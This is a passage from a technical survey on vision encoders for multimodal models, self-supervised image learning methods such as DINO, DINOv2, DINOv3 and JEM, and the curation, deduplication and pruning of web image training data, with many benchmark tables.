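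Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, tested how well models answer questions about images, and counted the computing used in every training stage, including pretraining the vision encoder. They trained all parts from scratch on the same sources of data. An encoder trained from random weights together with the language network did as well as a pretrained one. Using up to 15% of the computing to pretrain the encoder made little difference, and using 60% made the results clearly worse.

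In one comparison, removing the encoder altogether lowered the average score on 16 sets of visual questions from 44.4 to 39.0. Enlarging the shared language network by 0.4 billion weights, the size of the encoder, did not help, and the three enlarged versions scored between 38.6 and 38.8. Reserving the same number of extra weights for image patches in the first eight layers of the language network raised the score to 45.0. Models need some weights that work only on images, but those weights can be inside the language network and need no pretraining of their own.

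Brown and colleagues found that models without an encoder needed about three times as much computing as models with one at every size tested, whereas Chen and colleagues saw the gap narrow as models grew. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues kept their encoder the same size while enlarging the language network, so the encoder made up a shrinking share of the model. Brown and colleagues enlarged the vision weights in step with the rest.

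They also tested whether a better pretrained encoder helps when the computing used to pretrain it isn't counted, as for anyone who downloads one. They pretrained encoders with up to six times as much computing as the shortest run, then gave each the same training with a language network. The longest pretraining raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the model whose encoder had the shortest pretraining answered visual questions best.

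## Learning from images without labels

Most encoders that process images for language models were trained on images paired with text. This excludes pictures without text, and a caption describes only a little of what its picture shows. In self-supervised learning, a program makes puzzles from each image and the network learns by solving them. Any picture can then be a training example, including uncaptioned medical scans and satellite images. If the method works well enough, a forecaster can count all the images on the web as potential training data, not just those with usable labels.

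### Two crops of one image

The most influential family of these methods began at Facebook with DINO. Caron, Touvron and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's photographs without their labels, as described in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). The model learns to give the same description to different views from the same photograph, such as a close-up of a dog's ear and a view of the whole dog.

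DINO uses two networks of the same design but with different weights, called the student and the teacher. Each outputs a score for every one of K categories, which have no names and no fixed meaning. For each image, training works like this:

1. The program cuts out two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the image, and several small ones that cover less than half. It also changes colours and adds blur at random.
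2. The teacher processes only the large crops, and the student processes all of them.
3. The program turns each set of scores into probabilities over the K categories, using exponentials and a temperature as CLIP does.
4. For every pair of different crops, a loss compares the student's probabilities pₛ for one with the teacher's probabilities pₜ for the other: L = −Σₖ pₜ(k) · log pₛ(k). It is low when the student gives a high probability to the categories that the teacher favours.
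5. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. The teacher's weights only drift towards the student's: teacher ← λ · teacher + (1 − λ) · student.

λ rises from 0.996 to 1, so at first each step mixes 0.4% of the student's weights into the teacher's. The teacher is therefore an average of many past versions of the student. Caron and colleagues found that this average performed better than the student throughout training, which gave the student a better model to imitate. They measured accuracy on ImageNet by labeling each photograph according to the most similar training images. Accuracy was 72.8% with the averaged teacher and 0.1%, the same as guessing, when the teacher was a copy of the current student.

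The best DINO network reached 80.1% with a linear probe. DINO's attention maps, which show how much weight the network puts on each patch, also contain information about where objects are. Masks made from one small network's maps overlapped with the true outlines of objects by 45.9% on average, compared with 27.3% when the same network had learned from ImageNet's labels.

### Why the network does not give every image the same answer

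The student can match the teacher perfectly without learning anything if both networks produce the same output for every image. Researchers call this collapse. It can happen when the same category gets all the probability for every image, or when all categories always get equal shares.

DINO prevents collapse with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centering subtracts each category's running average over recent images, which keeps any one category from scoring highest for every image. Sharpening divides the scores by a temperature between 0.04 and 0.07, which exaggerates the differences between them.

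Suppose there are three categories and the teacher's scores for a dog photograph are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The running averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first category scores high for everything. With a temperature of 0.05 for sharpening, and 1 without it, the probabilities are:

| Operation | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening only | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Centering only | 32% | 36% | 32% |
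| Both | 11% | 79% | 11% |

Sharpening alone gives most of the probability to the category that every image favours, and centering alone leaves the probabilities nearly equal. Together, they give most of the probability to the category in which an image scores unusually high. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, training collapsed.

### Filling in hidden patches

DINO's loss applies to a description of the whole image, but outlining objects or estimating depth requires good descriptions of each small patch, called dense features. To improve these features, *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second training task from an earlier method. The program hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to predict the teacher's probabilities for each hidden patch. If the hidden patch lies between two ears, for example, the student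 has to infer from the surrounding patches that it is part of a head.

Adding this puzzle raised the segmentation score on ADE20k, a test that labels each region of varied scenes, from 44.2 to 47.1. It raised ImageNet linear-probe accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. DINOv2 also spreads out its descriptions of images by adding a penalty of −log d for each image, where d is the distance from its description to the nearest other description in the batch. The penalty raised the score for finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark from 55.6 to 63.9.

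### From a billion random images to 142 million selected ones

Early self-supervised methods did well on ImageNet, but people had selected and sorted those photographs, so it was unclear whether the methods would work on arbitrary pictures. Goyal, Caron and colleagues tested this in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) with SEER, a network with 1.3 billion weights. They trained it on a billion random public Instagram images, without filtering them or removing duplicates. SEER's method is related to DINO's and avoids collapse by spreading each batch evenly over the categories.

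After fine-tuning, SEER reached 84.2% on ImageNet. The best earlier self-supervised network had reached 83.1% after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, so a larger network and nearly 800 times as many images gained about one point. SEER's features were much weaker when frozen. Goyal and colleagues trained a smaller network with the same method and compared it with one of the same design that Mahajan and colleagues had trained on hashtags:

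| Pretraining | After fine-tuning | Frozen features |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, no labels | 81.6% | about 65% |
| Images with hashtags matching ImageNet's classes | 82.6% | 81.6% |

Goyal and colleagues attribute the gap to the hashtags, which selected images of the same things that ImageNet contains. Random images gave a good starting point for further training, but the features learned from them did not already separate ImageNet's classes.

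The SEER team also varied the number of unique images, from one million to one billion, while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Good performance required only about ten times as many unique images as ImageNet has, but the networks in this test were fairly small. Mishra and colleagues later found that performance improved with up to five billion unique examples in a network of 2 billion weights, although their method also used text.

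Making SEER larger did not solve the problem with frozen features. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) describes a successor with 10 billion weights, also trained on a billion images. Oquab and colleagues report that it scored 79.8% with a linear probe.

DINOv2 reached 86.5% a year later with 1.1 billion weights and 142 million images, slightly above the 86.2% of a larger OpenCLIP network trained on two billion image-text pairs. A program chose the images by searching 1.2 billion web images for those most similar to images in existing collections, such as ImageNet and sets of landmark photographs. It typically took four matches for each image in those collections and used no text or labels.

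The method and the network design had also changed since SEER, so Oquab and colleagues tested the choice of images separately. They trained the same network for the same number of steps on three sets:

| Training images | ImageNet | Species of plants and animals | Segmentation, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 million random web images | 83.3% | 76.4% | 48.5 |
| 142 million selected web images | 85.8% | 86.4% | 47.7 |
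| Full ImageNet, 14 million | 85.9% | 85.6% | 46.6 |

Selecting the images raised accuracy at identifying species by ten points, even though the search had not used that test's images. ImageNet contains many animals, so some of the selected pictures probably resembled the test's. The random images gave the best segmentation score, perhaps because many of the selected pictures resemble ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object. The selected set, with ten times as many images as the full ImageNet, scored about one point higher on species and on segmentation, but no higher on ImageNet itself.

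### Self-supervised learning and CLIP on the same images

DINOv2 was strong on classic vision tests but did poorly as an image encoder for language models, especially on questions about charts and documents. This could be because it was trained without text, or because it was trained on different images from CLIP's, which included billions of web pictures. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, separated the two explanations by training both methods on the same two billion web images. In their project, Web-SSL, they used DINOv2's method to train networks called Web-DINO on the images alone, and trained CLIP on the images with their texts.

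To test question answering, they connected each frozen network to the same language model, trained the combination on questions about images, and averaged the scores on 16 benchmarks. For the classic tests they used linear probes. In these runs, each network saw every image once:

| Weights | Question answering: Web-DINO / CLIP | ImageNet: Web-DINO / CLIP | Segmentation, ADE20k: Web-DINO / CLIP |
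|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 / 52.3 | 84.7% / 83.4% | 46.6 / 41.3 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 / 53.2 | 85.7% / 84.8% | 50.2 / 43.0 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 / 53.0 | 86.0% / 82.4% | 49.1 / 44.8 |

Web-DINO was better than CLIP on the classic tests at every size. On question answering, it trailed CLIP at smaller sizes but kept improving as the networks grew, while CLIP levelled off at about 3 billion weights. At 7 billion weights, CLIP still scored higher on questions about text and charts (35.3 against 31.4), while Web-DINO scored higher on questions that depend mostly on looking, such as those about positions and distances.

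Larger networks did better only when they were trained on enough varied images. Fan and colleagues also trained Web-DINO networks with 1 to 5 billion weights on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and all of them scored between 46.0 and 46.4 on question answering.

They then trained the largest Web-DINO network for longer. Since there were only two billion unique images, the runs with four and eight billion images repeated the set two and four times:

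| Images seen | Question answering | Text and chart questions | ImageNet | Segmentation, ADE20k | Depth error, indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 53.9 | 31.4 | 86.0% | 49.1 | 0.380 |
| 4 billion | 54.4 | 35.6 | 86.3% | 47.4 | 0.416 |
| 8 billion | 55.2 | 39.4 | 86.5% | 42.1 | 0.491 |

Nearly all the improvement in question answering came from reading text and charts. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, while segmentation scores fell by seven points and depth error grew by more than a quarter.

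Choosing different training images also improved the reading of text and charts, without longer training. Fan and colleagues used a language model to help select the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, about 26 million, and trained a network with 2 billion weights on them. Training used two billion images in total, counting repeats, so each one appeared about 77 times. The network's score on general questions fell by about two points, but its score on text and chart questions rose from 26.8 to 40.4, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP network of the same size trained on all the images.

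Web-SSL is good evidence that a network can learn to handle written text in images without receiving captions. But captions may have influenced which images it trained on, because the two billion training images came from MetaCLIP, a public collection that followed CLIP's procedure of selecting image-caption pairs by their captions. CLIP's successors also still score higher in some settings. On question answering with small images, the best Web-DINO network scored 55.2 and SigLIP 2 scored 56.3. With images about 380 pixels wide, they scored 57.4 and 62.0.

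### DINOv3 and the decline in dense features

Meta's DINOv3 showed the same conflict between classification and segmentation. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 6.7 billion weights, mainly on 1.689 billion images selected from 17 billion on Instagram. They used DINOv2's losses and kept the learning rate constant so they could continue training for as long as it helped.

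Over one million training steps, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but segmentation performance on Pascal VOC peaked at about 200,000 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its early level. A network with about a billion weights showed a similar but milder decline.

Repeated images can't be the main cause. At 4,096 images a step, the network had seen about 820 million images after 200,000 steps, less than half the number in its training set. (A tenth of the steps used only ImageNet, so the network had seen those photographs many times.)

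The team found the cause by comparing the description of one patch with those of all the others in the same image. At 200,000 steps, a patch on an object was similar mainly to other patches on the same object. By 600,000 steps, it was also similar to many irrelevant patches. Over the same period, the patch descriptions became increasingly similar to the network's description of the whole image. They lost locality, meaning that each contained less information about its own part of the image and more about the image as a whole. This doesn't hurt a classifier that has to name the main object, but it makes it harder for a program to find the object's edge.

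Siméoni and colleagues think that the image-level loss gradually comes to dominate the patch-level loss. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports that segmentation also declines late in training with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. With MoCo v3, the patch descriptions end up varying in fewer independent ways, whereas with the original DINO the classes become harder to tell apart. Stopping at a better moment, instead of training until the loss levelled off, improved segmentation by 3% on average.

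### Gram anchoring

Stopping DINOv3 at 200,000 steps would have given up the later gains in classification. Siméoni and colleagues instead continued training with an extra loss that uses an earlier version of the network as a reference for how similar the patches of an image should be to one another:

L = ‖ X_S · X_Sᵀ − X_G · X_Gᵀ ‖²

X_S is a table in which each row is the student's description of one patch, scaled to length one. X_G is the corresponding table from the earlier version, called the Gram teacher. Multiplying either table by its transpose gives its Gram matrix, which contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two Gram matrices.

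In an image with three patches, two on a dog and one on grass, the Gram teacher might give the two dog patches a similarity of 0.8 and each dog patch a similarity of 0.1 with the grass. In the student, after long training, these similarities have risen to 0.9 and 0.6. The squared differences are 0.01 for the dog pair and 0.25 for each dog-grass pair. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 1.02, almost all of it because the grass has become too similar to the dog. The loss would stay the same if all three patch descriptions changed in a way that preserved their similarities, so the network can continue to learn about the image as a whole.

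The team added the loss after one million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. They got better results still by giving the Gram teacher images at twice the resolution and shrinking its output to match the student's:

| Refinement | ImageNet | Segmentation, ADE20k | Depth error, indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Gram teacher from step 200,000 | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
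| The same, with double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Gram anchoring raised segmentation scores by more than five points and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.2 points. A Gram teacher from training step 100,000 worked about as well, but one from step one million did worse because its patch descriptions had already deteriorated.

In the DINOv3 team's comparison, DINOv3 scored 55.9 on ADE20k, against 42.7 for SigLIP 2 and 38.9 for Perception Encoder. It was slightly behind them on ImageNet, with 88.4% against 89.1% and 89.3%. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 66.1 on COCO, about the same as one built on a version of Perception Encoder, which scored 66.0. The DINOv3 detector kept the pretrained network frozen and trained only 100 million weights, while the other trained about 2 billion.

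Other researchers have since used the technique outside ordinary photographs. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tumours, uses its own checkpoint from training step 200,000 as the reference. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), the benefits varied with network size. Anchoring a fairly small network to a DINO checkpoint made it much better at matching the same point across different views, while anchoring a larger one mainly made details of each patch's appearance easier to recover.

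### Training on patches alone

In October 2026, researchers at Meta showed that a network of DINOv3's size can keep good dense features without this repair. Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced JEM, which has no image-level loss at all. Its main loss takes two overlapping crops and makes the student's prediction for each shared patch match the teacher's. Two other terms prevent different kinds of collapse:

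- The first rewards the network for using many categories across a batch while giving a definite answer for each patch. Centering and sharpening push DINO towards the same two conditions. Without this term, ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.8% to 10.3%.
- The second keeps the patches of one image distinct. It requires that the similarities between patches in the teacher's earlier layers can still be recovered from the student's final output. Gram anchoring has a similar aim, but it needs a saved copy from earlier in training. The term made little difference in a network with 300 million weights. In one with a billion, the patches grew more alike after 250,000 steps without it, and including it raised segmentation by 2.7 points.

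The team trained a JEM network with 7 billion weights on about 140 million images, selected in the same way as DINOv2's. They also trained a network of the same size on the same images with DINOv2's method:

| | JEM | DINOv2's method | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected web images | 140 million | 140 million | 1,689 million |
| ImageNet | 86.9% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| Labelling each region, ADE20k | 54.4 | 51.9 | 55.9 |
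| Labelling regions and separating individual objects, ADE20k | 23.9 | 17.9 | 21.6 |
| Depth error, indoor scenes | 0.297 | 0.289 | 0.278 |
| Depth error, street scenes | 2.125 | 2.218 | 2.242 |

JEM beat DINOv3 at estimating depth in street scenes and on the combined test of labelling regions and separating objects, with a twelfth of the images and less than half the training. DINOv3 was slightly better at outlining individual objects in COCO, with 16.0 against 15.6, and was still better at naming what is in a picture. The comparison somewhat understates JEM's method because DINOv3, unlike JEM, trained on larger images at the end. LingBot-Vision's results showed a similar pattern.

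Seitzer and colleagues also measured how much additional images help when the method, network and length of training stay the same. They trained billion-weight JEM networks on the 14 million images of the full ImageNet and on the 140 million selected ones. With ten times as many images, ImageNet accuracy rose from 85.5% to 85.6% and segmentation on ADE20k from 51.2 to 52.3. The clearest gain was in indoor depth estimation, where the error fell by about 9%, from 0.363 to 0.329.

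## Choosing which web images to train on

Seitzer and colleagues trained on 140 million images that a program had selected from a much larger pool. Researchers call such selection curation, which covers filtering a raw pool, balancing it and removing duplicates. If performance depends on which images go into a training set as well as how many, the number of images on the web is a weaker predictor of future performance than the forecast assumes.

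Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021), in *Divide and Contrast*, studied contrastive training without text, in which a network learns to tell each image apart from the others in its batch. They found that it produced much worse features on less curated collections, such as the Flickr photographs of YFCC, than on ImageNet. They suspected that the images were too varied, since a network can distinguish a dog from a bridge and a restaurant menu without learning much about dogs. Their method sorted the images into groups and contrasted similar ones, which helped a great deal. Other teams changed the images instead of the training method.

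### From a web crawl to a training set

A crawl loses most of its images before anyone judges their quality. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) started with about 88 billion image addresses and their alt texts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It attempted to download 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion. Software then removed about 19% as unsafe and about 3% more as near-copies of test images. From the remaining 13.1 billion image-text pairs, *DataComp* drew 12.8 billion at random as a pool for experiments.

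**Near-duplicates.** The web holds many copies of the same product photograph or meme, often cropped or recompressed. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) looks for images with nearly the same meaning, including those with nearly the same pixels. It groups images by their features from a pretrained network and compares them only within each group. Comparing every pair in a collection of 440 million images would take about 97 quadrillion comparisons. Splitting the collection into 50,000 equal groups reduces this to about 2 trillion.

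*IronViT* (2026) describes a current version of deduplication. It sorts the images in each group by distance from the group's centre, farthest first, then removes any image that is too similar to an earlier one, even if the earlier one has itself been marked for removal. Keeping 60% to 80% of the images worked best on LAION. *FairDeDup* examines whether deduplication worsens the trained model's social biases and proposes a small change to the algorithm to limit this.

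A pretrained CLIP network can score how well a text fits its image by the cosine similarity between their embeddings. LAION kept only pairs that scored at least 0.28, roughly a tenth of a raw crawl. However, a picture of the words "summer sale" with the caption "summer sale" scores very high, even though a model learns little about objects from it. A later filter, T-MARS, therefore hides any text in the picture before scoring the pair.

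**Sampling evenly across groups** of similar images can keep rare subjects in the training set. From a pool of 900 selfies, 90 cats and 10 orchids, a random draw of 30 images gives about 27 selfies and probably no orchids, while taking ten from each group gives ten orchids. In practice, software forms the groups and splits common subjects across many of them, so even sampling still favors those subjects. Vo et al. (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore group the groups repeatedly and sample evenly from the top level down. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues used five levels, from 200 million small groups up to 25,000 large ones.

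**Searching from a seed set.** A program can also search for web images that resemble those in existing collections, as the DINOv2 team's did. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) warns that automated pipelines like this one rely on unverified sources, so an attacker could plant images for them to collect. Gadre and colleagues publish a digital fingerprint of every image in their pool, which lets later users detect when someone has replaced a file.

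Mishra and colleagues counted the words in the captions of Facebook and Instagram images, using WordNet to find words for visible things and to merge synonyms. They then showed the network fewer images with common words and more with rare ones. This raised the linear-probe accuracy of a fairly small network on ImageNet from 65.4% to 72.7% after 700,000 training steps. In a separate, shorter test, a filter on text match combined with a small change to the loss added only 1.1 points, from 71.7% to 72.8%. Some of the 7.3-point gain from resampling probably comes from the choice of WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's categories.

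### Experiments in which only the images differ

Siméoni and colleagues compared the curation methods by training on four different sets for 200,000 steps each:

| Training images | ImageNet | Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | Species (iNaturalist) | Finding the same Paris landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8% | 70.3% | 70.1% | 63.3 |
| Even sampling across groups | 85.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% | 85.2 |
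| Search from seed sets | 86.7% | 70.7% | 86.0% | 82.7 |
| Mix of both, plus public datasets | 87.2% | 72.8% | 87.0% | 85.9 |

Each run processed about 820 million images, so the network trained on the raw pool saw hardly any image twice, yet it did worst on all four of these tests. Curation helped far more on species and landmarks than on ImageNet. It cut the error from 29.9% to 13.0% on iNaturalist and from 15.2% to 12.8% on ImageNet. A forecaster who tracked only ImageNet would therefore underestimate how much the choice of images matters.

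The search did better on ImageNet and species, while sampling evenly did better on ObjectNet and landmarks, so the team combined the two methods.

DataComp turned this kind of experiment into a public contest. Gadre and colleagues fixed the network, the training code and the number of images seen, and let entrants change only the training set. They scored each resulting CLIP model zero-shot on 38 tests. Their own entries at the largest scale all processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats:

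| Pairs kept from the pool of 12.8 billion | Number kept | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1 |
| English text with a CLIP score above 0.28 (LAION's rule) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score, and similar to an ImageNet photograph | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3 |

Training on the smallest sets gave higher scores than training on the largest one. The last row is the set of 1.4 billion pairs that Nezhurina and colleagues later used for their scaling curves. The same network design scored 73.1% after equally long training on 2.3 billion LAION pairs. Reaching 78.5% on those pairs took a larger network and nine times as much computation.

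In Gadre and colleagues' tests, a larger random subset was always better than a smaller one, though the differences were slight until the subset became a small fraction of the pool. The improvement from filtering therefore came from which pairs the filters kept, and it varied by task. One filter kept only pairs with English captions that contained an ImageNet class name. On a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1% but lowered the average score for matching images with captions from 41.9 to 35.2, perhaps because captions that name an object describe less of the rest of the scene.

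### When pruning can beat a power law

Each further gain under a power law requires many more images than the last. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues suspected in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that this is because most new images repeat what the network has already learned. They calculated what selecting images can achieve in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

The model is a perceptron, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. One perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs. Another, the student, learns from them. With randomly chosen examples, the student's error is inversely proportional to their number, so halving the error takes twice as many. Selection, or pruning, works like this:

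1. Train a trial student, the probe, briefly on the whole pool.
2. Give each example x a margin, m = J · (y x), where J is the probe's weights and y is the correct answer, +1 or −1. A large margin means that the probe finds the example easy.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, those with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student from scratch on the examples kept.

Keeping the hardest examples helps when the pool is large, but keeping the easiest works better when it is small, because a model that has not yet learned the general rule gains little from the exceptions. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal in a real network trained on small photographs.

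If f, the fraction of examples kept, stays the same while the pool grows, the error at first falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, but then returns to the old power law. For the error to keep falling exponentially, f has to shrink as the pool grows. The student then continues to learn something new about the teacher's decision boundary from each example kept, whereas it learns less and less from each random example.

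Error falls exponentially with the number of examples that the student trains on. The pool they are selected from has to grow much faster, because the program discards a rising share of it. This pruning saves computing but uses up the supply of images more quickly, so it doesn't avoid the power law in forecasts based on the number of images on the web.

The result also depends on a good score. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool gives no further improvement, and the power law returns. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

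In practice, pruning scores are far from perfect. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten on ImageNet, and the best let them drop about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. One of the best needed no labels. It grouped the images with a self-supervised network and counted an image as hard if it lay far from the centre of its group. Pruning by any of the scores made rare classes rarer, so the team had to restore some balance by hand. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores generally fails once 30% or less of the data remains, the range where it would have to work to beat the power law.

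Web filters do nearly the opposite of Sorscher's pruning and keep the pairs whose text best matches the image. People had already cleaned ImageNet, but a raw crawl is full of pairs whose text has nothing to do with the image, and the hardest examples are often these mismatched pairs. DataComp's best filter kept 11% of its pool and gained seven points.

The two ideas can also be combined. In *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024), Abbas et al. removed near-duplicates from LAION, then pruned each group of images according to how complex its subject was. Their network used 27.7% of the data and computing of the same design trained on LAION in the usual way, and scored 1.1 points higher on ImageNet.

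### A strict filter suits a short training run

A small clean set has a drawback that appears only in long training, because the network has to go through it repeatedly. A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch measured this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) by training the same network on DataComp's whole pool of 128 million pairs and on the tenth of it that passes LAION's threshold.

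After 128 million training images, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered tenth scored 7.5 points higher than the one trained on the unfiltered pool, averaged over 18 tests. That lead then shrank, and after about 450 million images the unfiltered pool was ahead. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three to four times.

The team described this with a variation on the usual curve, error = a · nᵇ + d, where n is the number of images seen, d is the floor and b is negative. The further b is from zero, the more each image teaches. They let b weaken with every pass through the data:

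b on pass k + 1 = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of passes after which b has halved. The best tenth of the pool, as ranked by T-MARS, started with b = −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth with −0.10. If τ is 3 for the best tenth, its b over the first four passes is −0.18, −0.14, −0.11 and −0.09, so by the fourth pass it improves the model less than the fourth-best tenth does on its first. The measured curves crossed at about that point.

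How strictly to filter therefore depends on how long training lasts. According to the fitted curves, the best ImageNet accuracy comes from keeping the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million images seen, the top 20% up to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Although the team fitted the curves to each tenth separately, the curves also predicted the results of training on combinations of tenths well.

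DataComp's design could not show how the best filter changes as images are repeated more often. At each of its four scales, the number of images seen in training equals the size of the pool, so a filter that keeps 30% of the pool always repeats each image a little over three times on average. This is probably one reason Gadre and colleagues found that filters ranked similarly at every scale. A company whose computing grows faster than its supply of web images would repeat its filtered images more and more often, so it should loosen its filter over time.

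It is unclear how well these crossing points apply to larger pools. In contrastive training, doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons between images and texts, so repetition may do less harm in a pool of billions. The team also used a single batch size and could not say whether the exponents would hold for a pool 100 times larger.

### What a quality filter removes

Most of the tests above lean towards things that English-language web pages often show. Wang and colleagues checked what filtering does elsewhere. From their 100 billion web pairs they made three sets of 5 billion, all with English text. They drew one at random, selected another with a CLIP filter, and selected the last with a classifier trained on their own web data to spot mismatched pairs. They then trained the same network on each:

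| Average error | Images seen | Random | CLIP filter | Own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western-centred tests | 1 billion | 31.5% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| Western-centred tests | 30 billion | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural diversity tests | 1 billion | 60.8% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Cultural diversity tests | 30 billion | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |

The CLIP filter's advantage on Western-centred tests shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1 as training went on, while its disadvantage on cultural diversity grew from 0.8 points to 5.5. Repetition can't explain the difference, because all three sets were the same size.

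Results on individual tests differ even more. The CLIP filter cut the 10-shot error on bird species from 27.4% to 22.0%, but raised the error from 72.5% to 82.8% on naming the country in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 63 countries. A likely cause is that CLIP gives low scores to pairs about things that were rare in its own training data, so the filtered set has few of them too. The random set was also limited to English, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy already lost to that restriction.

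Curation can also raise the share of languages that are rare in a crawl. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together make up under 1% of the pages in Wang and colleagues' collection. The team raised each to 1% of the training data and left the rest unchanged. The language scores below measure how often the network fails to match an image with its caption. Every run processed 100 billion images.

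| Average error | 10 billion pairs, as found | 10 billion, rebalanced | 100 billion, as found | 100 billion, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rare languages | 77.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Other languages | 46.8% | 47.5% | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Western-centred tests | 27.6% | 28.5% | 26.9% | 27.6% |
| Cultural diversity tests | 46.7% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 43.3% |

Rebalancing 10 billion pairs improved results for the rare languages more than collecting ten times as many pairs did. Rebalancing lowered scores by less than one point on the other languages and on the Western-centred tests.

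Rebalancing the training data by language helps less when a language has very few examples. Maori appears on 0.001% of the pages, or roughly a million image-text pairs in the full collection, so raising its share to 1% means showing each pair about a thousand times. This reduced the error in finding the caption for an image only from 99.3% to 96.1%. For Swahili, which has about 46 times as many pages, the error fell from 79.5% to 65.8%.

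### Human choices in automatic curation

The best automatic collections depend on hand-made ones, although the forecast contrasts the two. For DataComp's winning filter, Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool into 100,000 groups, found the group nearest to each of ImageNet's training photographs, and kept only images from those groups. Part of the rise to 79.2% on ImageNet therefore comes from choosing images that resemble ImageNet. Resemblance doesn't explain all of the rise, since the average over 38 tests, which include satellite images and tissue samples, also rose by four points.

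DINOv3 uses ImageNet more directly. A tenth of its training steps use only ImageNet's photographs. In the first million steps, this repeats each photograph about 320 times, compared with roughly twice at most for a typical image from Instagram. Training ignores the labels, but people still searched for these photographs and approved them one at a time.

Sampling evenly across groups needs no seed set, and it accounts for most of DINOv3's gain on landmarks and about two thirds of its gain on species. Vo et al. report that sets chosen this way match or outperform manually curated ones for web images, satellite images and text. *Less Is More* (2026) selects satellite images for variety, both between images and within each one. On one archive, training on a selected 1% gave better features than training on everything. Satellites repeatedly photograph the same fields and oceans, so such an archive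 is probably more redundant than a web crawl.

Human choices are harder to remove from the networks that sort the images. DINOv3's program grouped images by their DINOv2 features, and DINOv2 had learned from images found with seed sets. *IronViT* sorts with CLIP-style networks trained on image-text pairs from the web that other people had filtered.

Software can now do some of the trial and error in choosing training images. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a coding agent chose examples for fine-tuning a model that answers questions about images, read the test scores, and kept or discarded each change. In one run, 10,000 random examples gave an average score of 32.4, and the agent reached 33.2 by taking 2,000 from each visual source. The agent judged every change by eight benchmarks that people had chosen, so it would have discarded a change that helped only on other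 tasks.

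## Rare objects and the number of examples they need

Wang and colleagues repeated the few Maori examples in a web collection many times, but their results for that language hardly improved. Objects can be rare in the same way. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the very many kinds of object that each appear in very few images. A forecast based on the total number of images doesn't account for the long tail, because a network can train on billions of pictures that include almost none of a particular kind of snake.

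### The tail in numbers

Sun and colleagues published some of the label counts for JFT-300M. More than 2 million images are labeled "flower", 3,250 are labeled "Subaru 360", a small car, and only 131 are labeled "train conductor". The dataset has 375 million labels across 18,291 categories, an average of about 20,500 each, but more than 3,000 categories have fewer than 100 images, and about 2,000 have fewer than 20. Those 2,000 categories, a ninth of the total, have at most 0.01% of the labels.

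Suppose one web image in 100 million shows a certain object. A random collection of 300 million images then contains about three examples, and has a 5% chance of containing none. A billion images contain about 10 examples, and 100 billion contain about 1,000. ImageNet's competition set has roughly 1,300 training photographs per class, so matching that for this object would take around 130 billion random images.

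### Accuracy and the number of examples

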